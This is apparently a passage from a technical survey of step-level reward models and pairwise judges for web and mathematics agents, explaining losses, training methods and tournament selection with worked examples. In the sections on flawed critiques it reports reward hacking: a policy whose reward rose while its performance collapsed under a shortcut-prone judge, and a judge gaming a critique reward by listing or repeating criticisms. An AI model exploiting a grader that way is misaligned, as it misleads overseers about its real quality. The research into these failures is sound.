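The pair-trained scorer does better than the regression scorer in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 9.6 points, but the smallest gains are within the variation the team saw between repeated runs. The two scorers also differ in training data as well as loss. The regression scorer learned from every step of complete transcripts, while the pair-trained scorer learned from a selection of high and low siblings, which could explain some of its advantage. To separate the two effects, a developer could train a scorer with squared error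 on exactly the messages in the pairs.

In tree search, the pair-trained scorer beat an outcome model of the same size by 2.0 to 3.0 points for the smaller models and 4.1 to 14.5 points for the larger ones. It helped less when the system completed five independent runs and used the scores to weight a vote on the answer. With the smaller models, the outcome model tied on one test and led on the other three by up to 1.2 points. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that voting depends on judging final answers, which an outcome model learns to do. Another possible reason is that the five runs soon diverge, while the scorer was trained to compare only steps that share a history. The larger pair-trained scorer still beat its outcome model in voting on all four tests, by 1.2 to 4.1 points, so this mismatch alone cannot determine which model does better.

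The team also replaced the agents with models from a different family without retraining the scorer. On GSM8K, tree search then solved 75.3% of problems with the pair-trained scorer, 67.3% with the outcome model and 64.1% with the agents' own probabilities as scores. A step's value depends on the policy that finishes the task, so replacing the agents can change it. A stronger policy may raise the values of two steps without changing their order, in which case a scorer trained on preferences would transfer better than one trained on values. The results are consistent with that idea but do not test it directly, because the experiment did not include a scorer trained to predict step values.

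### Ranking the steps inside one solution

Sibling pairs are alternative steps at the same state. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) instead compares successive steps of a single solution, which are at different states. It needs only the usual record of a solution with each step marked correct or incorrect, not a tree.

The ranking follows from how the chance of reaching the right answer changes along a solution. The chance should rise with each correct step, because fewer opportunities for a mistake remain. It should drop sharply after a mistake and keep falling with each further wrong step. Li and Li prove this ordering for an ideal policy that usually continues correctly from a correct state and is much more likely to succeed from there than from an incorrect one. They also checked it by having a 70-billion-parameter model complete each partial solution 32 times.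 The success rate was generally above 50% after correct steps and below 15% after wrong ones.

Their loss extends the Bradley–Terry idea from two candidates to a ranked list:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{r_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{r_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{r_w+\zeta}}.$$

Here C contains the correct steps in order, W contains the wrong steps, and r is a step's score. The entry for t = 0 represents the question before any step, and its score is fixed at 0. Each term compares a correct step with all earlier correct steps and every wrong step. Training adds the margin ζ to the wrong steps' scores, so the loss becomes small only when wrong steps score well below the correct ones.

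If a solution has one correct step scored 1.2 and one wrong step scored −3, the loss with no margin is 0.32. With a margin of 4, the wrong step counts as if it had scored 1, and the loss rises to 2.06. Lowering the wrong step's score to −6 reduces the loss to 0.42. The margin trains the scorer to leave a wide gap between correct and wrong steps, even when it already has them in the right order.

Li and Li tested the scorer by having it select one of up to 128 solutions to each problem, judging every solution by its lowest-scoring step. In their headline result, which used 128 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems, the new scorer reached 51.4%, compared with 39.8% for a scorer trained with cross-entropy on the same data. For solutions by two smaller policies, the new scorer's best results were 44.6% and 39.0%, compared with 42.0% and 37.0% for the cross-entropy scorer.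 The 11.6-point gain on the Llama solutions is unusually large, partly because the cross-entropy scorer got worse on them as the number of candidates grew.

The margin was essential. The table shows accuracy on the same problems with 128 solutions from each policy. The last row comes from the main experiment, which used about 13% more training data than the others.

| Training loss | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
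|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, ζ = 0 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 46.6 |
| Ranking, ζ = 2 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| Ranking, ζ = 4 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 48.2 |
| Ranking, ζ = 8 | 44.6 | 38.8 | 46.0 |
| Ranking, ζ = 16 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |

Without a margin, ranking did worse than cross-entropy for two of the three policies, so comparing steps was not enough to produce the gain. A margin of 16 also hurt performance. Li and Li explain that a very large margin makes the gap between correct and wrong steps outweigh the order of the correct steps.

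Changing the loss to rank the wrong steps among themselves, as the paper's theorem suggests, reduced accuracy on the MetaMath-Mistral solutions from 44.6% to 40.2% with a margin of 4. The training data mark every step after the first mistake as wrong without checking it, so the order of those steps is a poor source of preferences.

Fixing the starting score at 0 removes the invariance of the Bradley–Terry loss, since adding 10 to every step's score now changes the loss. But it does not make the scores accurate probabilities, because the same starting score applies to an easy question and to one that the policy almost never solves. In Li and Li's example, the scorer gives three correct steps chances of success between 42% and 49%, and then gives 0.4% to the step with the first error. The drop shows where the mistake is, but all three correct steps score below the starting value of 0, and the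 loss is meant to place them above it.

A ranking of steps within one solution is also little help in deciding which of two correct next steps is better. Li and Li extend their theorem to solutions that branch from a common history, but there too it only separates correct steps from wrong ones. When used to choose steps in a beam search, their scorer still raised accuracy over cross-entropy, from 26.4% to 31.6% for one policy and from 24.2% to 29.2% for another. The theorem's assumptions fit web navigation less well, because an agent can often go back after a poor click and avoid the sharp drop in the chance of success that follows an error in a calculation.

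### Using the scores one at a time

The case for a pair-trained scorer is strongest when an agent must choose among several candidates at one state. The agent needs only their ranking, and the training data consist of such choices. Like a pointwise scorer, a pair-trained scorer takes one pass per candidate, and its scores don't depend on the order in which candidates are presented. In the system of Yazdani and colleagues, a scoring pass took 0.16 seconds, while an agent needed about 19 seconds to write a message. Reward models for generated images that train on pairs and then rate one image at a time have the same practical advantages.

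Search across several states is harder to justify, because the scorer must compare steps from different parents after training only on sibling pairs. Yazdani and colleagues ran a beam search with five candidates per state. The scorer ranked only siblings when the search kept one partial run, but up to 15 candidates from three different parents when it kept three. With the larger pair-trained scorer, the wider search improved results on all four tests, including a rise from 73.4% to 77.5% on GSM8K, so the scores were evidently usable across parents. But the wider search brought a similar gain on GSM8K, from 55.0% to 60.3%, when the agents' own probabilities were used as scores. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that pair training had produced a common scale.

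Guan et al. and Yazdani et al. both restrict scores to the range from −1 to 1, which matches the rewards for wrong and right answers in their searches. This rules out large shifts, such as adding 10 to both scores, but smaller shifts remain possible. For example, scores of 0.7 and 0.5 give the same Bradley–Terry loss as 0.2 and 0. The restriction also limits how confident the scorer can be. Scores can differ by at most 2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88, so the loss on any pair is at least 0.13.

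Discarding the size of the gap also matters during training. Suppose two scorers each choose the worse of two clicks at one state in ten. The first errs where the clicks differ in value by 0.05, and the second where they differ by 0.70. Their pairwise accuracy is the same, but the first scorer's errors lower the success rate by an average of half a percentage point per choice, and the second's by seven points. The standard Bradley–Terry loss weights both kinds of pair equally. A developer could require a larger score difference where the estimated value gap is larger, but training would then depend again on the noisy value estimates that pairing was supposed to avoid.

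Because its scores have no fixed zero, a pair-trained scorer could return the same 1.2 and 0.4 on the sold-out page as on a page where the purchase is nearly complete. A developer could use finished runs to convert scores into chances of success, but a single conversion would work only if the arbitrary shift b(s) were similar across states.

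## Judges that read both candidates together

A pair-trained scorer learns from comparisons but scores each click separately. A pairwise judge reads the state and both clicks as a single input and compares the clicks directly.

### What joint reading adds

Suppose the sorting menu on the shoe page offers "Price, low to high" and "Price, high to low", and the policy proposes a click on each. The two candidates are almost identical as text. A scorer has to identify the sort direction in each one separately, and a small error in either score could hide the difference. A judge that reads both together can find the words that differ and check them against "cheapest" in the task.

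A judge can also choose criteria to suit the pair. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe this formally for judges of whole responses. They assume that a set of qualities z and weights w determines each preference, and that the weights depend on the task and on both responses. A Bradley–Terry scorer has to compress all of this into one number per response, so it falls back on weights that work on average across its training data. Applied to two clicks at state s, the contrast is between

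$$w(s)\cdot z(s,A)-w(s)\cdot z(s,B)\quad\text{(two scores)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w(s,A,B)\cdot\big(z(s,A)-z(s,B)\big)\quad\text{(one joint reading)}.$$

When the choice is between sorting the list and opening the first pair, the agent can undo either click, so the judge can give most of the weight to finding the lowest price. When the choice is between opening the first pair and pressing "Buy now" on it, neither step helps to compare prices, so the judge should focus on the purchase being final.

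Some systems make this choice of criteria explicit. The prompt in *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a model list the concrete differences between two answers, rate their importance, and then derive criteria from those differences. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) starts with criteria written in advance and adds others by comparing answers during training. One of its examples asks how to test for carbon dioxide. Any answer that mentions limewater turning milky meets the prepared criterion, so an answer that also explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets no extra credit.

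If the correct click is the one with the higher step value, separate scores can express the same preference as a judge that reads both candidates, and a perfect scorer would always choose correctly without seeing the alternative. Joint reading may help because real scorers are imperfect, and finding the relevant difference between two candidates may be easier than estimating each value accurately enough to compare them.

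### What a judge doesn't guarantee

Let g(s, A, B) be the probability that the judge picks the first candidate when A comes first and B second. With a Bradley–Terry scorer, swapping the clicks always swaps the probabilities, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. A judge behaves this way only if it happens to satisfy

$$g(s,A,B)+g(s,B,A)=1.$$

Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when B comes first. Coming first is therefore an advantage. A developer can remove this asymmetry by running both orders and averaging the results, which gives A 70% but takes twice the compute.

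Zhang and colleagues prompt the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses. In their benchmark, the correct action can appear first or second, so a judge gains nothing by always choosing the first. Neither precaution ensures that a judge will choose the same response from a given pair when the order is swapped.

Averaging also doesn't prevent cycles. A judge might prefer sorting to opening the first pair because only sorting addresses the word "cheapest". It might prefer opening the first pair to scrolling because a product page shows the stock. And it might prefer scrolling to sorting because scrolling can't reset the filters. Each verdict is defensible, but together they leave no best click. Step values can't form a cycle, so at least one verdict must be wrong about which click is more likely to lead to success. Such cycles are possible because the judge can change criteria from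 one comparison to the next, which is also its main advantage.

A verdict alone carries less information than a set of scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can work out the preference from the criteria each response meets, but not the reverse. An accurate written analysis can supply the missing information.

### WebArbiter's input and output

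WebArbiter, the web judge that Zhang and colleagues developed, writes such an analysis. Its input at step p is

$$x=\big(I,\;o_p,\;a_{<p},\;c_{<p},\;(a_p^1,c_p^1),\;(a_p^2,c_p^2)\big).$$

Here I is the user's instruction, o is the current page as an accessibility tree, and a and c with the subscript "<p" are the earlier actions and the policy's reasons for them. The last two brackets hold the candidate actions, each with its own reason. The prompt also gives the addresses of the starting page and the current page, since an address can reveal whether the agent is on, for example, a search results page or a checkout page. Actions refer to page elements by their numbers, as in "click [331]".

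WebArbiter writes weighted criteria, then compares the two candidates and chooses one. It derives new criteria from the instruction and the page at each comparison, whereas Web-Shepherd, the checklist-based scorer, writes one checklist from the instruction. WebArbiter's prompt doesn't allow it to declare a tie or reject both candidates.

In one example, an agent has to create a milestone (a dated target for a project) on GitLab, a site where programmers manage shared code. One candidate opens "Project information" and the other opens "Issues". WebArbiter weights progress towards the milestone at 45%, whether the action refers to a suitable element at 25%, and avoiding detours at 20%. It rates both elements as valid and correctly chooses "Issues", on the grounds that users create milestones in that section.

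These weights add up to 90%, and in another of the paper's examples they add up to 110%. They are part of the text the model writes before its answer, and no program uses them to calculate a total. They may influence the answer without determining it.

Zhang and colleagues also describe two mistakes by WebArbiter. In the first, the user wants to see a to-do list, and the two candidates are clicking the list's link and hovering over it. WebArbiter gives the most weight, 40%, to "correctness and safety" and picks hovering because it might reveal something without leaving the page. Hovering does nothing on this page, but the accessibility tree doesn't record the effects of hovering.

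In the second case, the user wants to change a status message. One candidate gives a convincing reason for using the "Set status" option, but refers to element 6780 instead of the correct element, 6678. WebArbiter lists correct element reference among its criteria, yet accepts the wrong number and chooses that candidate. The number was available to check, but the judge seems to have relied on the policy's description. Including the policy's reasons in the input gives a judge information about an action's purpose, but a well-worded reason can also make a faulty action look better.

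### Training on a teacher's justifications

WebArbiter was trained on about 30,000 pairs from the Web-Shepherd team's collection of expert and rejected actions. The first stage, called reasoning distillation, used 10,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning used the rest. The main versions of WebArbiter start from general-purpose language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The judge writes its justification j one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

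$$\pi_\theta(j\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\pi_\theta(j_l\mid x,j_{<l}).$$

In the first stage, OpenAI's o3 model acts as the teacher and writes a justification ĵ for each of the K = 10,000 pairs. The team then trains the judge to make these texts as probable as possible by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{L_i}\log\pi_\theta\big(\hat{j}^{(i)}_l\mid x^{(i)},\hat{j}^{(i)}_{<l}\big).$$

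If the judge gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11. The verdict is a few tokens at the end of a text that may run to several hundred. Most of the loss therefore comes from the analysis, so this stage mainly teaches the judge to write analyses like o3's.

As the paper describes it, the teacher sees both actions and is told which one is preferred. Its justifications therefore reach the right answer, but some may defend a choice that o3 wouldn't have made on its own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge inherits the teacher's biases and may overfit to superficial patterns, which is why they add the second stage.

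### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In the second stage, the judge writes its own justifications. A program reads only the final answer ŷ and gives a reward R of +1 if it matches the label y and −1 if it doesn't. Training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\hat y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{j\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j\mid x)}\right].$$

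The reference model π_ref is a fixed copy of the judge from the end of the first stage. The second term, a KL penalty, grows when the judge writes text that π_ref would be unlikely to produce. It is meant to keep the style of reasoning stable while the verdicts improve.

The penalty is light because β is only 0.001. If the log ratio averages 50, the judge's texts are typically e⁵⁰ times as likely as they were under the distilled model. The formula as written then gives a penalty of 0.05, while the rewards for a right and a wrong verdict differ by 2.

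The team optimised this objective with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. For each pair of actions, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges write G = 7 justifications. Each one receives an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the group's:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R},\qquad \bar R=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}R_i,\qquad \sigma_R=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)^2}.$$

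Suppose the judge compares clicks A and B on the shoe page seven times, writing a justification each time, and correctly chooses A five times. It gets a reward of +1 for each correct choice and −1 for each wrong one, so the rewards have a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.90. Each correct justification gets an advantage of (1 − 0.43)/0.90 = 0.63, and each wrong one gets (−1 − 0.43)/0.90 = −1.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the five correct justifications and lowers it for every token in the two wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability.

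A group produces a training signal only when its verdicts disagree. If all seven are right or all seven are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero. A judge that is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of pair gets all seven right in about 70% of groups, so training increasingly depends on the pairs that are still difficult for it. Because the formula standardises the rewards, using 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages.

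*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which judges pairs of whole responses, used the same reward earlier. It started with models that had already learned to reason at length and trained them with GRPO on about 420,000 pairs, without a distillation stage of its own.

### Predicting only the verdict

A simpler judge writes no analysis and outputs only "Response 1" or "Response 2". Developers can train it with ordinary cross-entropy on the answer:

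$$L_{\text{verdict}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This resembles the Bradley–Terry loss, but the probability comes from reading the two clicks together and need not be consistent with any scores given to them separately.

Such a judge needs much less compute to run, since it produces a few tokens where WebArbiter may produce hundreds, and it gives a probability directly. Its weakness is that it must finish the comparison before producing its first token. Zhang and colleagues trained one as a baseline for WebArbiter.

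*Reward Reasoning Model* compares a judge that writes its reasoning with one that gives only the verdict, using the same training data and base models. On reasoning problems in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, writing the reasoning raised accuracy from 79.5% to 90.0% for judges with 7 billion parameters and from 90.9% to 98.3% for those with 32 billion. But the smaller judge did worse on safety questions when it wrote its reasoning (80.7% against 85.5%), and the larger one did worse on difficult chat questions (81.1% against 85.1%). Over the whole test, the gains were only 2.0 points for the smaller judge and 0.8 for the larger.

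Choosing what to click probably falls between these types of question. A judge needs some reasoning to decide whether a page offers a shorter route to a milestone, but may need very little to recognise that "Sort by price" fits the word "cheapest".

### A model that trains on its own comparisons

WebArbiter judges steps that another model proposes. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for mathematics that proposes several next steps, compares them, and then trains on its own preferences.

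The team first gathered training examples for both tasks. For writing solutions in steps, they used 28,889 worked solutions, which OpenAI's o1 model had divided into steps. For judging, they trained a separate PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it in a tree search to find good and bad candidates for the same next step. They then had o1 compare each pair and explain its choice. They kept a pair only if o1's choice matched the PRM's and stayed the same when the candidates were swapped. This left 4,679 examples, of which they held back 500 for testing.

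The model then solves new problems one step at a time. At each step, it writes six candidates and compares each with the others. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step and forms a preference pair with the candidate that has the fewest. If all the candidates have the same number of wins, the model goes back a step.

Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model. If h is the problem and the steps so far, s⁺ the best candidate and s⁻ the worst, the loss is

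$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^+\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^-\mid h)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with each step's score equal to β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of the round. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the better step by 2 and lowers that of the worse step by 3, the difference in scores becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

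The team repeated this cycle three times, with 400, 800 and then 1,200 problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and accuracy on the 500 held-back comparisons, both in per cent. M1 is the model before any training on its own preferences.

| Model | 7B, mathematics | 7B, judging | 72B, mathematics | 72B, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 51.3 | 92.8 | 55.9 | 95.6 |
| M2 | 53.8 | 91.6 | 59.4 | 95.8 |
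| M3 | 54.2 | 92.0 | 59.3 | 95.2 |
| M4 | 55.7 | 92.2 | 60.6 | 95.6 |

Both models improved at mathematics, by 4.4 and 4.7 points, but their judging hardly changed. The loop seems to have used the models' existing judging ability to improve the solutions they write. The high judging scores call for some caution because the test contains only contrasting steps on which the PRM and o1 agreed.

About four fifths of the larger model's average gain comes from eight problems on two very small tests, because each test counts equally in the average. The model solved three more of the 30 AIME problems and five more of the 40 from the AMC, another American school competition. On the other four tests it gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points. The smaller model's gains were spread more widely across the tests and included 3.8 points on MATH.

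An older form of self-rewarding, in which the model scores whole solutions, did worse. The smaller model went from 51.9% to 53.1% over the same number of rounds, while the larger fell from 57.1% to 55.8%. This comparison can't show that pairwise judgement was responsible, because the new method also judges steps instead of whole solutions.

The loop also changed how the models write. On MATH, the 72-billion-parameter model went from 8.4 steps per solution to 5.5, while the average step became 58% longer, so solutions stayed about the same length. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think longer steps are better steps, but also connect the change to the model's preferences as a judge. If the judge favours longer steps regardless of quality, training on its own judgments will reinforce that preference, and no outside label in the loop corrects it.

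### Right verdicts with flawed reasons

Reinforcement learning on verdicts can reward unsound reasoning, because a judge choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing. This problem is much less serious in mathematics, where a wrong derivation rarely ends in the right number, so a correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that outcome rewards therefore suit mathematics much better than pairwise judging. They note that developers who train mathematical models often remove or rewrite multiple-choice problems because the answers can be guessed, which isn't possible when the task itself is to choose between two responses.

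In the shoe example, five of the seven justifications chose click A. Suppose three of the seven were sound and chose A, and the other four were flawed, with verdicts no better than coin flips. We would expect two of the flawed justifications to choose A. Those two get the same advantage as the sound ones, 0.63, so training makes their faulty reasoning more likely. The other two each get −1.58, so training still discourages flawed analysis on average, but with a lot of noise. The problem is worse if the flawed analysis relies on a shortcut that usually works. A judge that prefers whichever action has the longer explanation might be right 80% of the time, and most of its bad reasoning would then receive full reward.

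Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often judges reach correct verdicts with flawed critiques, using pairs of whole responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences. A model extracted the main points of the human and judge critiques and checked how far they overlapped. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. On mathematical problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

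The paper also reports that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques. Together with its accuracy figures for the same three models, this suggests that verdicts with flawed critiques were right about 54%, 58% and 45% of the time, which is close to chance. A critique counted as flawed if it missed what the human annotators considered important, so some of these critiques may have been valid in other ways. The team checked this measurement against only 49 hand-labelled examples, where it was right 92% of the time.

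Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found this pattern in *R-Align* and linked it to training. They compared judges' reasons with reference explanations on three benchmarks of whole responses. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with a reward for the verdict alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. This share also rose on the other two benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, it rose on those two but fell slightly on HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them, which may favour judges that reason as it does.

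A judge's unsound reasons can matter even when its verdicts look good. Lai and colleagues used two judges with nearly equal accuracy to train the same policy. One was the untrained 14-billion-parameter model. The other was the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, which gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The policy improved steadily under the first judge. Under the second, its reward kept rising while its performance collapsed, which suggests that it had learned to exploit the judge's shortcuts. This is only suggestive evidence, because it comes from a single comparison and the judges also differ in size and training.

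### Rewarding the critique as well

The remedy that Wang, Wang and colleagues propose is to reward the critique too. They measure its overlap with the human critique by F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's main points that match a human one) and recall (the share of human points that the judge found). If people made two main points and the judge makes three, two of which match, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. The critique passes if F1 is above 0.5. The reward is then

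$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and the critique fails}\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and the critique passes.}\end{cases}$$

Lai and colleagues use a stricter rule that gives 1 if the verdict and the reasons are both right and 0 otherwise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, multiply the verdict reward by a measure of how many human reasons the judge found and how high it ranked them. The table applies three of these rules to the seven justifications on the shoe page, with λ set to 1. Each entry is the advantage of one text.

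| Reward | Sound reasons, right verdict (3 texts) | Flawed reasons, right verdict (2 texts) | Wrong verdict (2 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.63 | +0.63 | −1.58 |
| Verdict plus critique bonus | +1.03 | −0.17 | −1.37 |
| Both required | +1.15 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

The bonus mildly discourages lucky guesses, which would be encouraged without it. The strict rule treats a lucky guess like a wrong verdict, which removes the reward for guessing but also ignores that one of the two verdicts was correct.

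Wang, Wang and colleagues had human critiques, which are expensive, for only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, they trained another model to predict the reward from the two responses and the judge's critique. They kept updating this model during training because its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed.

The critique reward improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven tests of preference accuracy, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The average rose from 61.6% to 63.4% (the paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%). The effect was larger when another model used the judge's critiques to revise its own answers. On a programming test, the revised code was correct for 87.2% of problems with the new judge's critiques, compared with 82.3% with critiques from a judge trained on verdicts alone.

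The new reward led to new forms of gaming. When the team rewarded recall alone, the judge listed as many criticisms as it could. With F1, it eventually began repeating the same criticism, so the team had to tell the grading model to check for repetition.

These measurements concern whole responses, so a judge of web actions may behave differently. WebArbiter's second stage rewards only the verdict, so the same incentive exists, although it starts from o3's justifications and the KL penalty discourages large changes. An agent choosing a click uses only the verdict, so a wrong reason does no immediate harm if the choice is right. A wrong reason matters more when the agent reaches an unfamiliar site where a shortcut no longer works, or when a person reads the analysis to learn why the agent acted.

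The remedy would be harder to apply to web actions without a similar collection of human critiques. But some claims in a web judge's analysis are easier to check than a critique of an essay. For example, a program could look up element 6780 in the accessibility tree and withhold the reward if the analysis wrongly calls it the "Set status" option.

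## Choosing among more than two candidates

A pairwise judge compares two candidate steps at a time, but a policy may propose five, so the developer needs a procedure for turning several comparisons into one choice. These procedures differ in how many judge calls they require and how much a wrong comparison affects the final choice.

### Knockouts and win counts

In a knockout tournament, a program pairs the candidates at random, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winners go into the next round until one remains. If the number of candidates is odd, one advances without a match (a bye), as in *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025). Every match removes one candidate, so choosing among N candidates takes N − 1 calls to the judge.

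*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a simpler version that shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next candidate in the list. This also takes N − 1 calls.

The main alternative is to compare every pair and count wins. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives the formula

$$w_i=\sum_{j\neq i}W_{ij},$$

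where W is 1 if candidate i beats candidate j and 0 otherwise. The agent makes the click with the highest count. The self-rewarding mathematics model described earlier chooses among its six candidate steps in this way. If a developer runs both orders of each pair, a click can receive half a win when the two verdicts disagree.

*Joint Consistency* (2026) describes two other ways to summarize the same verdicts: Elo ratings, which change after each comparison, and Bradley–Terry scores, which are fitted to all the results. When every pair has been compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the candidates in the same order as their win counts, so these scores are mainly useful when some pairs haven't been compared.

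The table compares the costs for five clicks, supposing that the shoe page takes 8,000 tokens and each click with its reason takes 100.

| Procedure | Calls for N candidates | Calls for five | Tokens read for five | Successive rounds for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scorer | N | 5 | 40,500 | 1 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 4 | 32,800 | 3 |
| Running champion | N − 1 | 4 | 32,800 | 4 |
| Every pair once | N(N − 1)/2 | 10 | 82,000 | 1 |
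| Every pair in both orders | N(N − 1) | 20 | 164,000 | 1 |

The knockout needs the fewest calls, but each round can start only after the previous one finishes. A developer with enough hardware can run all ten pairs at once and get an answer sooner.

### How errors add up

Suppose one click is the best and the judge prefers it to each rival with probability 0.82, independently. The best click then beats all four rivals with probability 0.82⁴, or about 45%, which is what best-of-N accuracy would measure. A knockout is more forgiving, because the best click plays at most three matches. With random byes, it survives with probability

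$$\left(\tfrac15+\tfrac45\cdot 0.82\right)\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot 0.82\right)\cdot 0.82\approx 0.62.$$

Each bracketed term adds the chance of a bye to the chance of playing and winning. The running-champion method does slightly worse, at 59%, because a click that is first or second in the list has to win four times.

With win counts, the best click can also be chosen without winning all four of its matches. If matches between the other candidates are coin flips and the program breaks ties at random, it chooses the best click about 66% of the time. Using ten calls instead of four therefore increases the chance of choosing the best click by about five percentage points.

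In practice, errors tend to cluster because some states are harder than others. If a judge got every comparison wrong at 18% of states and every comparison right at the rest, all these procedures would choose correctly at 82% of states, and extra comparisons would not help. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 had pairwise accuracies close to 82%, and their best-of-N accuracies were well above the 45% expected from independent errors, so their errors were partly clustered.

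Choosing the best candidate is harder in larger groups. With 16 candidates and independent errors, the best one beats all 15 rivals 5% of the time, but wins a four-round knockout 45% of the time. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, reports that the judges were less reliable at selecting a verified run from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at judging a single pair.

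More candidates can help, however, if several of them are acceptable. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute*, analyse knockouts between whole solutions. If a candidate in round i is correct with probability p, and the judge prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one with probability at least q, then

$$p_{i+1}\ge p_i+(2q-1)(p_i-p_i^2).$$

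With q = 0.82 and 30% of the initial solutions correct, the winner is correct at least 75% of the time with eight candidates and 87% with 16. Extra rounds help here because any correct solution is acceptable. A web page may offer several good clicks, but often there is only one.

### Repeating a comparison until its winner is clear

A developer can also use extra calls to repeat each comparison. Taking the majority of three raises the chance of a correct judgment from 82% to 91%, and the best click's chance of winning the knockout from 62% to 80%. If the program stops a match once one click has two wins, this takes between nine and ten calls on average. Comparing every pair once takes about as many calls and picks the best click 66% of the time. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one call to the next.

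*Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes comparison-based tree-of-thoughts (C-ToT), in which a language model chooses among intermediate reasoning steps. The method pairs the steps at random, keeps the winners, and continues until a chosen number remain. The number of times it repeats a comparison depends on how closely matched the two steps are. Losing steps can return in later rounds, in case the model misjudged them.

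To decide one match, the program tracks r, the number of comparisons so far, and p̂, the share that the first step has won. It then calculates a margin of uncertainty:

$$\hat c=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2r}\log\frac{4r^2}{\delta}}.$$

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. The program keeps comparing while

$$\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|\le \hat c-\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad r\le n,$$

where ε is the tolerance for nearly equal steps and n is the budget. When either condition fails, the step with more wins advances, and the program breaks a tie at random. Later rounds of the tournament use smaller values of δ and ε.

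Suppose δ is 0.05, ε is 0.1, and click A wins every comparison with click B. After three comparisons, p̂ is 1 and the margin is 1.05. The program continues because 0.5 is below 1.05 − 0.1 = 0.95. It stops only after 14 straight wins, when the margin has fallen to 0.59. If the judge prefers A 82% of the time, the match takes about 33 comparisons. At 55%, it usually uses the whole budget, which is about 150 comparisons under the paper's formula. The rule therefore uses the most comparisons on the closest matches, although a wrong choice between two similar steps often does little harm.

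Zhang, Han and colleagues capped each match at three comparisons in their experiments. With the example's values, the rule can't stop a match that early, so the procedure becomes a best of three.

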